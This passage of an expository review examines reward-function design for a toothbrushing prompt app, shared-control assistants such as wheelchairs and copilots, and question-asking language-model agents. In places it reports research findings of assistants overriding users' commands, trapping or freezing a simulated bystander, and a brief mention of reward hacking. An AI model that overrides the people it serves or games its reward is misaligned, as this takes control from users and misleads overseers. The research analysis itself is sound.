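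The deployed algorithm only approximates this ban. It sends each prompt at random, with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. When the estimated benefit of a prompt is zero, the probability is about 0.3, which would mean about 42 prompts over 70 days. Even at the minimum of 0.2, a participant would receive about 28 on average. Randomness helps the algorithm keep learning and lets researchers measure the effect of prompts afterwards. Some of the burden on participants therefore serves the research, and the reward function doesn't count it separately.

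The algorithm's model also blurs the thresholds, because a plain sum cannot reproduce a sudden step. If a good brusher's recent prompting were equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the best-fitting straight line through the deployed penalties would give the following values.

| Recent prompting | Actual penalty | Penalty on the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −31 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 32 |
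| 0.6 | 80 | 64 |
| 0.9 | 120 | 111 |

At 0.4, the line gives a penalty of 32 where the reward function has none, which is more than a typical prompt gains. At 0, it gives a bonus for prompting. The real model uses more information, so its errors would differ but have the same cause. Halving the weights would halve the mistaken penalty at 0.4. The line also depends on how often people fall into each range, so a different group of participants would face a different effective penalty under the same reward function.

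### Annoyance counts only if it reduces brushing

The penalty stands in for a calculation that an MDP algorithm would make for itself. Such an algorithm sends a prompt when

gain in brushing now > loss in future brushing caused by the prompt

A contextual bandit treats the right-hand side as zero, so Trella and colleagues add C as a "crude proxy" for the missing loss. The algorithm learns from R, which they call the *surrogate reward*. They judge the algorithm by the *true target*, which is the total of Q over the whole study.

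COACH's penalties for prompts were partly based on a value judgement about independence. The Oralytics penalty is instead a forecast of how many seconds of future brushing will be lost because of a prompt today, so in principle it has a correct value that could be estimated from data. If a prompt today makes each of the next ten prompts 3 seconds less effective, the correct penalty is 30 seconds.

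The user's annoyance has no value of its own in this calculation. Suppose someone hates the prompts but reliably brushes for ten seconds longer after each one. If their later brushing doesn't suffer, the correct penalty is zero, and the best policy under the true target is to prompt them at every opportunity. Someone who enjoys the prompts but has stopped responding to them should receive fewer.

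There is a reasonable case for this choice, since the toothbrush can measure brushing but not irritation, and people use the app to improve their dental health. However, Trella and colleagues describe their reward as maximising healthy brushing while minimising burden. This sounds like a tradeoff between two objectives, but they count only brushing in their evaluation.

### Simulated users who tire at the same thresholds

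To choose the weights, the designers tested values from 0 to 180 for each weight on simulated users. They based the users' ordinary brushing on the ROBAS 3 study. Nobody in that study had received prompts, so the designers themselves had to supply the effects of prompting.

Simulated users habituated when they had received too many prompts. Their response to later prompts shrank to 80 percent, 50 percent or nothing, depending on the version of the simulator. A week later, the response shrank further if the user was still receiving too many prompts and recovered completely if not. For each pair of weights, the designers ran the 140 decisions with 72 users and repeated the study 100 times. They scored the results by average brushing and by the brushing of the user at the 25th percentile, which gave six grids across the three versions of the simulator.

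A zero penalty was the worst choice in every grid. Larger weights generally worked better when habituation was stronger. For users at the 25th percentile, the best value of ξ₁ was zero, presumably because poor brushers rarely meet its condition. No pair of weights was best throughout, so the designers planned to use 100 for both as a compromise between average and worse-off users.

But the test assumed much of what it was supposed to show, because the simulator used the penalty's own trigger conditions to define when a user had received too many prompts: recent brushing above 111 and recent prompting above 0.5, or recent prompting above 0.8. The results show that the penalty helps if people tire of prompts in the way the designers expect. They can't show how it would perform if someone tired when recent prompting reached 0.3, or never tired. Choosing weights with this test also risks overfitting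 the reward to it.

The simulator also limited the harm that prompts could do. A prompt could never reduce the brushing that immediately followed it, so no simulated user skipped a session out of irritation. A habituated user brushed as they would have without the app.

For the final choice, Trella and colleagues used twelve versions of the simulator, now based on 31 people from ROBAS 3 instead of 13. The weights affected average scores less than they had in the 2023 grid, where scores with the strongest habituation ranged from roughly 84 to 96 seconds per session. In the new simulator, they ranged from about 69 to 72 seconds if prompts had the larger of two assumed effects, and varied by little more than a second if prompts had the smaller. In similar simulations by the same team, the standard error was about half a second. The simulator's habituation thresholds still matched those in the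 penalty.

### A pilot result that the designers did not believe

The designers reduced the weights after a pilot study in which nine people used the app for 35 days. People who had recently received more prompts tended to brush for longer, which suggested that the penalty was unnecessary. The pilot also suggested that sending a prompt reduced brushing. Trella and colleagues considered this second result "nonsensical" because they believed a prompt could only help or do nothing, and it made them doubt the first result too. They settled on weights of 80 and 40, which still gave good results in the simulator.

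Nine people are too few to settle either question, and the designers were right to be cautious. But irritated users might well respond to a prompt by brushing less. The designers' belief that this cannot happen also shaped the simulator, so neither the simulations nor the pilot could change their minds.

This belief also affected the algorithm's starting assumptions. In the pilot, the estimated effect of a morning prompt was −57 seconds of brushing for someone who had not opened the app the day before, with recent brushing and prompting at the middle of their ranges. For someone who had opened it, the estimate was 53 seconds higher, or about −5. The designers set the −57 to zero but kept the 53. The starting assumption in the trial was therefore that a prompt would add 53 seconds for people who had recently opened the app, although the pilot estimate for them was close to zero. An assumption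 this large can affect early decisions as much as the penalty does, and it is not part of the reward function.

### What the algorithm learned in the trial

The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm in an Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial enrolled 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles. The system saved seven participants' data incorrectly, which left 72 for analysis.

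The researchers examined 16 situations to see whether the algorithm had learned when prompts help. For each one, they built simulated users from the trial data, removed any benefit of prompting in that situation, and reran the algorithm 500 times. If the estimates from the real trial looked like those from the reruns, the apparent learning was probably due to chance.

The algorithm learned that an evening prompt helps if the person has brushed poorly, has received few prompts and did not open the app the day before. It learned that a morning prompt does not help if the person has brushed almost ideally, has received prompts 45 percent of the time and did open the app. It also seemed to learn that morning prompts help poor brushers who have received several prompts and have not opened the app, but the reruns produced much the same pattern.

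The finding about good brushers goes against the algorithm's optimistic starting assumption about people who open the app. It also needs careful interpretation, because the algorithm learns from R, which includes the penalty. No penalty applies at these exact levels of brushing and prompting, but they are just below the thresholds, so the model may extend the penalty to people it was not meant for. The reruns would account for this if they used the same reward, which they appear to have done.

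The trial data suggest that the penalty rarely applied. The researchers chose the 16 situations using the quartiles of recent brushing and recent prompting. The upper quartiles were about 100 seconds for brushing and 45 percent for prompting, both below the penalty's lowest thresholds, so sending a prompt would have carried no penalty in roughly three-quarters of cases or more. The penalty may have kept prompting low, but the algorithm also sends a prompt only about 30 percent of the time when it estimates no benefit, and that setting alone could explain much of the low rate.

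None of this shows whether the prompts improved brushing. The trial's registry record, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, lists testing this as the primary aim and app engagement as a secondary one. Trella and colleagues leave the primary analysis to a later publication, which does not seem to have appeared yet.

The team expected to begin a second phase in spring 2025. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, a copy of the registry entry, lists a start date of January 2026 and an expected end date of September 2027. All 230 participants will use the toothbrush and record their brushing in an app, but only one group will receive coaching. According to Veeva's *personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial*, the primary outcome is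 the change in brushing frequency and duration over 19 weeks. The trial could show whether the coaching works, but it cannot isolate the effect of the penalty, because the groups will differ in feedback, education and prompts all at once.

### Prompts that the reward function did not control

In the first trial, the phone could receive new decisions only when the participant opened the app, which then downloaded a 70-day schedule. The algorithm chose the first two weeks of prompts using the information it had, and after that each prompt had a 50% chance of being sent. Someone who had ignored the app for more than two weeks would therefore have received prompts half the time, more often than the algorithm usually prompted people whom prompts did not help. Research staff tried to prevent such gaps by sending a text message after five days and telephoning five days later. The reward function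 did not account for the burden of these contacts.

Timing was another problem. The app scheduled its prompts around the brushing times that participants reported at the start. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) compares these fixed times with actual brushing times in the trial's data. *SigmaScheduling* (2025) tests a way to schedule decisions before brushing, using data from 68 participants.

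A badly timed decision affects Q as well as the user's patience. Suppose someone says they brush at eight but brushes at half past six. The app makes its morning decision at seven, and the rules assign any brushing before then to the previous evening's window. If the person also brushed that evening, only the first session in the window counts. The morning therefore scores zero, and if the app sent a prompt at seven, the algorithm records that the prompt failed. A designer who saw many such failures might conclude that people had become tired of prompts and raise the penalty.

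*Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* excludes ten participants because synchronisation faults led to messages outside their intended 70-day study period, which no weight on burden could have prevented.

### Burden in two other health apps

LowSalt4Life 2 is a trial of an app that helps people with high blood pressure eat less salt. When a participant arrives at a restaurant or grocery store, the algorithm can send a notification. The researchers wanted to reward low-salt choices but had no practical way to detect them at that moment, so they instead rewarded the algorithm if the person opened the app within 30 minutes (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025, *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*).

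The researchers acknowledge that this proxy could fail. In the first months, someone who opens the app is probably looking for low-salt food. By the last month, a successful participant may choose low-salt food from habit and no longer need the app. The algorithm would then receive no reward for that person's good choices and might send fewer reminders than the researchers would like. They accepted this because reminders can burden participants, who may also habituate to them.

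Gonzalez and colleagues' reward function has no burden penalty, but an error in its proxy partly acts as one. The error reduces notifications for people who stop opening the app, whether they have learned to avoid salt or have given up. The researchers mention an explicit penalty like the one in Oralytics as a possible future improvement.

ADAPT, a trial due to start in autumn 2026, replaces a fixed penalty with a model of how burden develops. Its app suggests physical activity up to twice a day to improve how people feel about being active. Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*, assume that a suggestion can help directly but can also make the app seem less useful, which would weaken its effect in later weeks. Unlike the bandit in Oralytics, the algorithm plans for those later weeks. It estimates how useful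 each person finds the app from signs such as whether they view its pages, wear their activity tracker and complete surveys.

One version of ADAPT's algorithm includes perceived usefulness in the reward. Each week the algorithm adds the new estimate, multiplied by the discount factor, and subtracts the old one. Over many weeks these terms cancel, apart from the starting value, which the algorithm cannot change. They may speed up learning, but they don't change the best policy. Perceived usefulness therefore matters only through its effect on how people later feel about exercise, much as annoyance matters in Oralytics only through its effect on brushing. But ADAPT's users can act on their annoyance more directly, by turning the suggestions off for a while.

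## Shared control: three ways to put autonomy into the reward

In *shared control*, also called shared autonomy, a person and an agent steer the same device, such as a robot arm, a drone or a powered wheelchair. The agent can replace the person's command with its own, whereas a toothbrushing app leaves the user to decide whether to brush. The person usually knows where they want to go, and the agent is often better at fine steering. Designers have tried to protect the person's autonomy by penalising the agent for departing from a command, by subtracting reward for every override, and by rewarding the agent for how much the person's actions can still influence.

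A small example shows how much these can differ. A woman in a powered wheelchair is at a crossroads on a grid. Corridors two squares long lead north to a window, east to a table and west to a door. She pushes the joystick north. Her hand is unsteady and it is nearly lunchtime, so the agent still gives the table a probability of 0.6 and the window 0.4. On each turn the chair can move one square or stay still.

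### A hidden goal and a squared penalty

The operator's goal is also uncertain for the robot arm built by Javdani and colleagues, who treat that goal as the hidden state of a POMDP. They assume that people steer fairly efficiently towards what they want, so each joystick movement raises the probability that the goal is one of the objects it would help to reach. The robot then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over all possible goals.

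In the wheelchair example, where each move subtracts 1 point, this favours the table. Going east leaves one move if she wants the table and three if she wants the window, an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8. Going north leaves an average of 2.2, staying put 2.0 and going west 3.0, so the agent drives east, against the joystick.

The cost function in the user study did contain something for autonomy. Javdani and colleagues added the term (a − u)², where *u* is the motion the user commands and *a* is the motion the robot makes. Suppose that each unit of speed towards the likely goal saves *w* points. The robot then minimises (a − u)² − wa, which gives

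a = u + w/2

so it adds the same push to every command, and keeps pushing even if the user commands nothing. A squared penalty is close to zero for small departures. It limits how hard the robot pushes but never makes a small push too expensive. The planning method weakened the term further. To estimate future costs, Javdani and colleagues assumed that the user would let go of the joysticks and the robot would finish alone, so the plan included no cost for overriding later commands.

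Ten people with experience in robotics used this system and a simpler one to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. The simpler system guessed the single most likely object and blended in its own steering only as the arm got close. People were faster with the new system but leaned towards the simpler one. On a scale from 1 (prefer the simpler system) to 7 (prefer the new one), the average was 2.9. When asked whether they would like to use each system, they gave the simpler one 4.9 out of 7 and the new one 4.1. Neither difference was statistically significant. One participant, who agreed that the new system was faster, wrote, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of it's own".

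The ratings differed more on whether people felt in control than on whether the robot did what they wanted. Some users probably disliked the robot moving for them even when it moved in the right direction. A larger weight on the squared term might have helped them. But if they disliked any movement they had not asked for, the term had the wrong shape, because a larger weight would have made the unwanted movements smaller without eliminating them.

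The users also had very different strategies. One who preferred the new method let the robot do most of the task and corrected it occasionally, while people who preferred blending often steered against the robot. Their steering violated the user model's assumption that every input indicates the user's goal and is not a reaction to the robot. Javdani and colleagues suggest learning a separate cost function for each user.

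### The acceptable action closest to the command

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, moved the tradeoff out of the reward function. Their "copilot" learns by trial and error how valuable each action is, given the situation and what the user is doing. It discards any action whose value falls below the best action's by more than a fraction α of the difference between the best and worst, then takes the remaining action most similar to the user's. At α = 0 the copilot always takes the best action, and at α = 1 it always takes the user's.

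For the wheelchair, the best action (east) and the worst (west) differ by 1.2 moves. Going north gives up 0.4 of a move, a third of that difference, so the copilot obeys the joystick if α is at least a third. Suppose the western corridor ends in a staircase, so that going west counts as 20 moves in total. The difference between best and worst grows to 18.2, and the copilot obeys the joystick at any α above about 0.02. The staircase makes the copilot far more tolerant of detours even though the user was not heading for it, so the same α can make the copilot strict in one place and lenient in another.

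Twelve people tested the copilot in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Reddy and colleagues set α to 0.6 by judgement, to suit the game's difficulty and the average player's skill. When the player pressed nothing, α dropped to 0. All twelve landed successfully more often and crashed less often with the copilot than alone. Players found the copilot especially useful for avoiding crashes, but also somewhat inconsistent and too aggressive in steadying the craft at the expense of its descent.

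In simulations, the best α was about 0.5 for pilots who reacted slowly or sometimes pressed the wrong key, but 0 for one who never used the main engine. An α chosen for the average pilot will suit some pilots badly. In a test with four people and a real drone, Reddy and colleagues avoided a compromise by setting α to 1 whenever the person pressed a key and 0 otherwise. People typically turned the drone until its camera faced the right object, then let the copilot fly to the landing pad.

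### A charge for each override

Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021), in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, put the cost of interference back into the reward function by counting overrides:

reward = task reward − λ × (1 if the agent's action differs from the user's, otherwise 0)

Overriding the woman's command saves 0.4 moves on average, so the agent lets her go north if λ is above 0.4. Unlike the squared penalty, this penalty is the same for a slight correction and a complete reversal, so small corrections are no longer worth making. But once the agent decides to intervene, the penalty gives it no reason to stay close to the user's command.

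Tan and colleagues illustrate the effect of λ with a simulated person who crosses a grid, earning 10 points for reaching a goal and losing 10 for walking into water. At λ = 3, the agent intervenes only when the person is about to enter the water. As λ falls towards zero, it also corrects detours.

They also tried a budget, which caps the number of overrides per game but, unlike the penalty, doesn't require each override to gain a minimum number of points. The agent can see how many overrides it has left, and once it has none, every user command goes through. Suppose a player makes ten mistakes and correcting each would gain 10 points. With the penalty at λ = 3, the agent corrects all ten, but with a budget of four it corrects only four. If another player makes only four mistakes, each worth a tenth of a point, the agent with the budget can correct them all, while the agent with the penalty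 corrects none.

In a third version, the designer sets a target rate of overrides, and the program adjusts λ to meet it. If the target is 10 percent, each override raises λ nine times as much as a step without an override lowers it, so λ stays level on average when the agent overrides one command in ten. Tan and colleagues present this as a setting users can understand, since it means they don't want to lose control more than 10 percent of the time.

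They compared these methods with Reddy and colleagues' copilot, using four simulated pilots in Lunar Lander and one simulated player in Super Mario Bros.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | Best score for the fewest overrides in almost every case; close to the best possible score in Mario with 21 percent of actions overridden |
| Budget | Similar to Reddy and colleagues' method for three of the four Lunar Lander pilots; very poor for the slow-reacting one, whose games lasted longer and needed more overrides |
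| Self-adjusting penalty | High scores, but many overrides even with a target of 0, 10 or 20 percent |

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the self-adjusting penalty, which was meant to spare designers from choosing λ, worked worst for people who want very few interventions. Someone who asks for 10 percent may get much more, because the agent still intervenes when the benefit exceeds the current penalty. The fixed penalty worked best, but choosing its value requires a thorough understanding of the game's scoring. In Lunar Lander, Tan and colleagues tried thirteen values between 0 and 50.

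No real users rated any of these agents in the reported experiments. Tan and colleagues consider the number of overrides a reasonable proxy for the user's experience. The comments in Javdani and colleagues' study give that some support, since people objected to losing control even when the robot was helping. But a pilot may mind one override just before landing more than twenty small corrections on the way down, even though the first adds only one to the count and the corrections add twenty.

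In *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, Schaff and Walter (2020) instead train an agent to make the smallest change to the user's action that satisfies a set of constraints that do not depend on the user's goal. The agent improved the performance of human and simulated pilots in Lunar Lander and a simulated drone task. The designer no longer has to choose a penalty for overrides but must decide how good the result has to be, a choice that Tan and colleagues consider just as demanding.

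### Measuring what the person could still do

The methods so far compare the agent's action with the command the user has just given. *Empowerment* instead measures how much a person's actions can influence future states. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (short for "Assistance via Empowerment"), define the empowerment of a state *s* as

E(s) = max over p(A) of I(A; S | s)

where A is a sequence of actions the person could take, S is the state they would end up in, and p(A) is a way of choosing among the sequences. I is the *mutual information*, the amount that knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the outcome. It equals H(S) − H(S | A), where H(S) is the uncertainty about the final state beforehand and H(S | A) is what remains once the actions are known.

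If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. With a dead joystick it is zero, because all actions lead to the same state. From the crossroads, the woman can reach seven squares in at most two moves, so her empowerment is log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits. From one square along any corridor, she can reach only five, which gives 2.32 bits.

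| Next action | Expected moves left | Same, plus a penalty of 1 for an override | Empowerment afterwards (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, as commanded | 2.2 | **2.2** | 2.32 |
| East, towards the table | **1.8** | 2.8 | 2.32 |
| Stay at the crossroads | 2.0 | 3.0 | **2.81** |
| West, towards the door | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.32 |

The agent that minimises expected moves takes her east, and the one with the override penalty takes her north. The one that maximises empowerment keeps her where she is, which preserves her option to go anywhere but prevents her from using it.

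Du and colleagues' reward function does not normally use empowerment alone. It is

R = original reward + c × empowerment of the human

where the original reward covers objectives such as avoiding collisions, and the coefficient *c* is a weight like any other. Suppose the original reward subtracts the expected number of moves left. Looking one turn ahead, the chair goes east if *c* is below about 0.41 and stays at the crossroads if it is higher. Even if the agent were certain that she wanted the table, it would keep her at the crossroads at any *c* above about 2.1. The agent also collects the empowerment bonus on every turn, so over a longer period a smaller coefficient could be enough to keep her there.

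### Help without guessing the goal

The main argument for empowerment is that an agent can help without knowing what the person wants, and so cannot be misled by a wrong guess. Du and colleagues tested this on a grid where a simulated person was surrounded by four blocks that only the agent could move. They compared empowerment with goal inference, in which the agent estimates the person's goal from their movements.

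| Method | Trials in which the person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, true goal among two candidates | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, true goal missing from the two candidates | 55% | 3.30 |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |
| Simpler proxy for empowerment | 100% | 6.71 |

Goal inference failed when the agent put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, so the agent got no further evidence that it had guessed wrong. An agent maximising empowerment would have moved the block, because that gives the person another square to reach. But with a short, correct list of goals, inference was as reliable as empowerment and nearly twice as fast, and Du and colleagues recommend it in that case.

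Computing empowerment was too slow for training with real players, so Du and colleagues used a proxy in Lunar Lander. From each position, they simulated ten flights with random actions and measured the variance of the final positions. This is much faster, but variance is an imperfect measure of choice because it can rate two distant options above five nearby ones. On a line, endpoints at 0 and 10 have a variance of 25, while endpoints at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 have a variance of 2. A gust of wind could also raise the score by scattering the endpoints, even though it reduces the pilot's control, so the proxy assumes that random disturbances are equally strong everywhere.

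Another problem in shared control is that the pilot and copilot fly the same craft, so variance in its position measures how freely the craft can move, not how much of that movement the pilot decides. A copilot could keep the craft highly manoeuvrable while ignoring the pilot's commands.

Twenty people played 50 rounds with each of two copilots. They landed successfully in 33 percent of rounds with the copilot trained on the empowerment bonus and 17 percent with the one trained without it. They also agreed more strongly that the first copilot made parts of the task easier (an average of 6.4 out of 7, against 5.55). They rated their own control higher with the first copilot (4.7 against 3.6), but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. The evidence is therefore much better that the bonus helped people land than that it gave them more autonomy. Participants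 commented that the copilot steadied the craft but left them with less control over the side thrusters.

The coefficient in this study was 0.001, which performed best with simulated pilots in a search from 0.00001 to 10. Higher values made the copilot steadier, but when the coefficient was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a craft in the air has more possible futures than one on the ground. The wheelchair gets stuck at the crossroads for the same reason.

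### From possible actions to actual ones

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced the variance proxy with an estimate learned from behaviour. They use *effective empowerment*, the mutual information between the actions a person actually takes and the states that follow. This measure does not maximize over all the ways the person might act, so options the person never uses do not add to it.

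They tested their assistant in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Its partner was a simulated player trained to imitate humans. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 with the new assistant, 69 with one that acted at random and 5 with Du and colleagues' method. That method had succeeded in a small grid, but it also did worse than random on grids with more obstacles than the original test.

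Myers and colleagues also prove that if the assistant plans far enough ahead, the person's average reward is at least a constant times the square root of their effective empowerment. The proof assumes that people choose better actions more often, that they can eventually reach every state, and that their goals are spread evenly over all possible states. The last assumption is strong, because a wheelchair user is far more likely to want to reach the table than a spot in the middle of the corridor. The result also covers only the average over possible goals, so an assistant can satisfy it while obstructing someone with one particular goal.

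Effective empowerment can never exceed the uncertainty in the person's own actions. If the woman always turned east at this crossroads, her effective empowerment there would be zero whatever the agent did. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) build a programming assistant on this property in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Routine code is easy to predict, so typing it gives the programmer little influence over the result. The assistant should write that code and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make.

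To train the assistant, Ellis and colleagues take a program that a person wrote, cut it at a random point, and have a language model estimate the probability of each following token (a word or part of a word). They multiply these probabilities and keep the longest continuation whose product stays above a threshold. If the next tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, the running products are 0.95, 0.86, 0.77 and 0.31. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant learns to suggest the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer. The product shrinks with length, so even if every token had a probability of 0.97, the suggestion would stop after 22 tokens.

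In a study with 18 programmers, 78 percent preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. It made 38 percent fewer suggestions, and the programmers accepted them 31 percent more often and later deleted 26 percent fewer of the characters they had accepted. This is better evidence than the simulated kitchens provide, but one small programming study cannot show how the method would work for other tasks.

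The training objective has no explicit penalty for interrupting, but the designers still choose the threshold that determines how much the assistant writes before handing back control. The method also treats whatever a language model can predict as something the programmer does not need to decide. If the programmer deliberately departs from convention, the assistant may confidently complete the conventional version.

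### Unwanted options and other people

More options are not always better. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child and will then have fewer choices about where to go on holiday. An assistant that maximised their options might try to prevent this. Finishing any task can also reduce a person's options, since people often use their freedom to commit to something. Like COACH's penalties for prompts, empowerment is only a proxy for autonomy, and designers must still decide when a user's present choice should outweigh their future ones.

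An agent that empowers its user may also take options away from someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied simulated five-by-five grids containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. The assistant's reward covered only the user. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's effective empowerment was lower than it would have been with an assistant acting at random. They tested 100 layouts for each type of assistant.

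| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered, empowerment objective | Bystander disempowered, goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

If any drop in the bystander's empowerment counts as disempowerment, as in Yang and colleagues' formal definition, an assistant with no consistent effect on the bystander would still disempower them in about half of the layouts. The figures near 50 percent are therefore weak evidence of systematic harm, but the 96 percent for goal inference is hard to explain this way. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inference assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal and froze the bystander to stop it. The empowerment objective already assumed that the bystander moved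 randomly, so the assistant had less reason to freeze them.

Empowering the user could still seriously harm the bystander in some layouts. One assistant, which could push boxes but not pull them, moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there until the end. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. This second assistant had done nothing to the bystander, so a penalty for overriding people's actions would not have changed its behaviour.

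One remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the reward. Yang and colleagues tried this with equal weights in 110 layouts. The original assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but it significantly reduced the user's reward. The designer now has to weight empowerment against the task and the bystander against the user, and Yang and colleagues say there is no ground truth for the second weight.

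## Language-model agents trained with a penalty for asking

Ellis and colleagues' programming assistant learned from programs that people had already written. An agent that asks questions has to practise in conversation rather than learn from a fixed record, because the user's next message depends on what the agent asked.

The usual method is reinforcement learning. A language model attempts the same task several times, and a program scores each finished conversation. Training then makes the model a little more likely to write what it wrote in the better conversations and a little less likely to write what it wrote in the worse ones. Most of the systems below use a version called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the push that each conversation gives depends on

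(its score − the group's average score) / the standard deviation of the group's scores

Training these agents takes a great many conversations, which is the reason *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) gives for using a user simulator. The simulator is now normally another language model instructed to play the user. The main system in this section trained for 200 rounds with at least 64 conversations in each, or at least 12,800 in all. Its developers later paid real participants $5 per task, and at that rate the training conversations would have cost at least $64,000.

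### Three rewards for one conversation

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, trained a model to fix software and answer research questions for users who give vague instructions. They had a language model strip most of the detail from precise task descriptions, which cut the average description for the software tasks from 194 words to 11. The agent sees the short version, and a simulated user answers its questions from the full one. Each simulated user also has a preference about how the agent should ask, such as one question at a time or none at all.

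The reward function adds up three parts: task success, the effort of answering the agent's questions, and fit with the user's preference.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The agent completes the task | up to +1 |
| Every question is low-effort | +0.05 |
| Each medium-effort question | −0.1 |
| Each high-effort question | −0.5 |
| The agent fully complies with the user's preference | +0.05 |
| The agent violates the preference | −0.1 to −1 or more, depending on the preference |

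A question is low-effort if the full description contains the answer. It is medium-effort if the user thinks about it and has to reply "I don't know", and high-effort if the user would have to look something up or inspect the code. The simulator sorts questions into these classes.

Suppose a user reports a confusing error when removing a column from a table and wants only one question at a time. In conversation A, the agent asks one question whose answer is in the full description, then finds the fault. In conversation B, the agent sends two easy questions in one message, then asks a single question that the user can't answer, and also finds the fault.

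| | Conversation A | Conversation B |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | +1 | +1 |
| Effort | +0.05 | −0.10 |
| Preference | +0.05 | −0.50 |
| Total | 1.10 | 0.40 |
| Score used in training | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The bonuses don't raise Conversation A's total because the training procedure limits every total to between 0 and 1. They can therefore affect a total only if the agent falls short on the task or incurs a penalty elsewhere.

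Most of B's loss comes from the preference penalty, which varies widely with the user's preference. An agent loses 0.1 for each question that is too long for a user who likes short ones, and 0.5 for each message that asks several questions when the user wants one at a time. It loses 1 point if it asks any question of a user who wants none. If the user wants at least three rounds of questions, it loses 1 point for each missing round. Conversation A would score 0.05 with the user who wants no questions and 0 with the one who wants three rounds, although the agent solved the problem after a single easy question.

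Sun and colleagues say they chose the main coefficients empirically, to balance the agent's questioning and to prevent reward hacking, meaning high scores earned in ways the designers did not intend. In preliminary tests without bonuses or penalties, the agent asked 4.65 questions per task, 51 percent of them good. With penalties alone it asked 0.81, 90 percent of them good, and with both penalties and bonuses it asked 1.10, 93 percent of them good. Like SC with his handwashing prompter, they picked the numbers that produced the behaviour they wanted, without asking users whether a question they couldn't answer was a tenth as bad as a failed task.

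### How the cut-offs change the exchange rate

Ignoring the small bonuses, a high-effort question raises the expected reward only if it more than doubles the agent's chance of success. The penalty for the question halves the reward for success but has almost no effect on a failed task, which already scores about 0 and can't go lower because of the cut-off. If the values in the table were simply added, without the cut-off, the question would have to raise the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points.

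If the agent has a 20 percent chance of succeeding unaided, a high-effort question is worthwhile once it raises that chance above 40 percent, whereas the plain sum would have required 70 percent. A medium-effort question has to raise the chance only to about 22 percent, instead of 30. The agent therefore has more freedom to bother people when it is likely to fail, which may be sensible but does not seem to be what the table specifies. Two high-effort questions remove nearly all the reward for success, so more questions after that bring almost no further penalty.

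The GRPO formula alters the weights again because it divides each group's rewards by that group's standard deviation. Suppose that seven of eight attempts at an easy task score 1.00 and the eighth scores 0.95 because of one medium-effort question. In another group, seven attempts score 1 and the eighth fails with 0. After the division, the lowest-scoring attempt has the same negative advantage in both groups. Training therefore discourages a question on a task that the agent nearly always solves as strongly as it discourages a failure elsewhere. The published ratio holds only among attempts at the same task.

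### Results against simulated users

The agent started from Seed-OSS-36B, an openly available language model. For software, it learned to find the functions that need changing. Sun and colleagues tested it on 488 problems from SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports. The success measure is F1, which penalizes both missing a function that needs changing and naming one that doesn't. The effort column below gives the share of conversations that the simulator rated low-effort throughout. The preference column covers only conversations in which the agent asked a question.

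| Model | Task success (F1) | Low effort | Preference followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-OSS-36B before training | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 36.6 | 13.0 |
| Trained on all three rewards | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |
| Without the effort reward | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 |
| Without the preference reward | 55.5 | 87.2 | 47.3 |
| Task reward only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |

Training with the full reward function barely reduced task success compared with training on the task alone. The effort and preference rewards did conflict, since removing either one improved the score on the other. On the second test, in which the agent had to find answers in a large collection of documents, the effort score rose less, from 37.6 to 47.7 percent. Averaged over both tests and all three measures, training raised the model's score by 16.7 points.

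An agent that asks no questions can still score poorly on effort. If it answers a vague request with a wrong solution, the conversation counts as high-effort because the user must find and correct the mistake. This rule is reasonable, but it makes the effort score partly a second measure of task success, so some of GPT-5's low score may reflect wrong solutions given without asking rather than tiresome questions.

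The trained agent learned when to ask as well as how. When requests were vague, the share of software tasks on which it asked a question rose from 50 to 100 percent. It still rarely asked when the request was precise. Unanswerable questions became more common at first during training and then declined, but without the effort reward they kept increasing.

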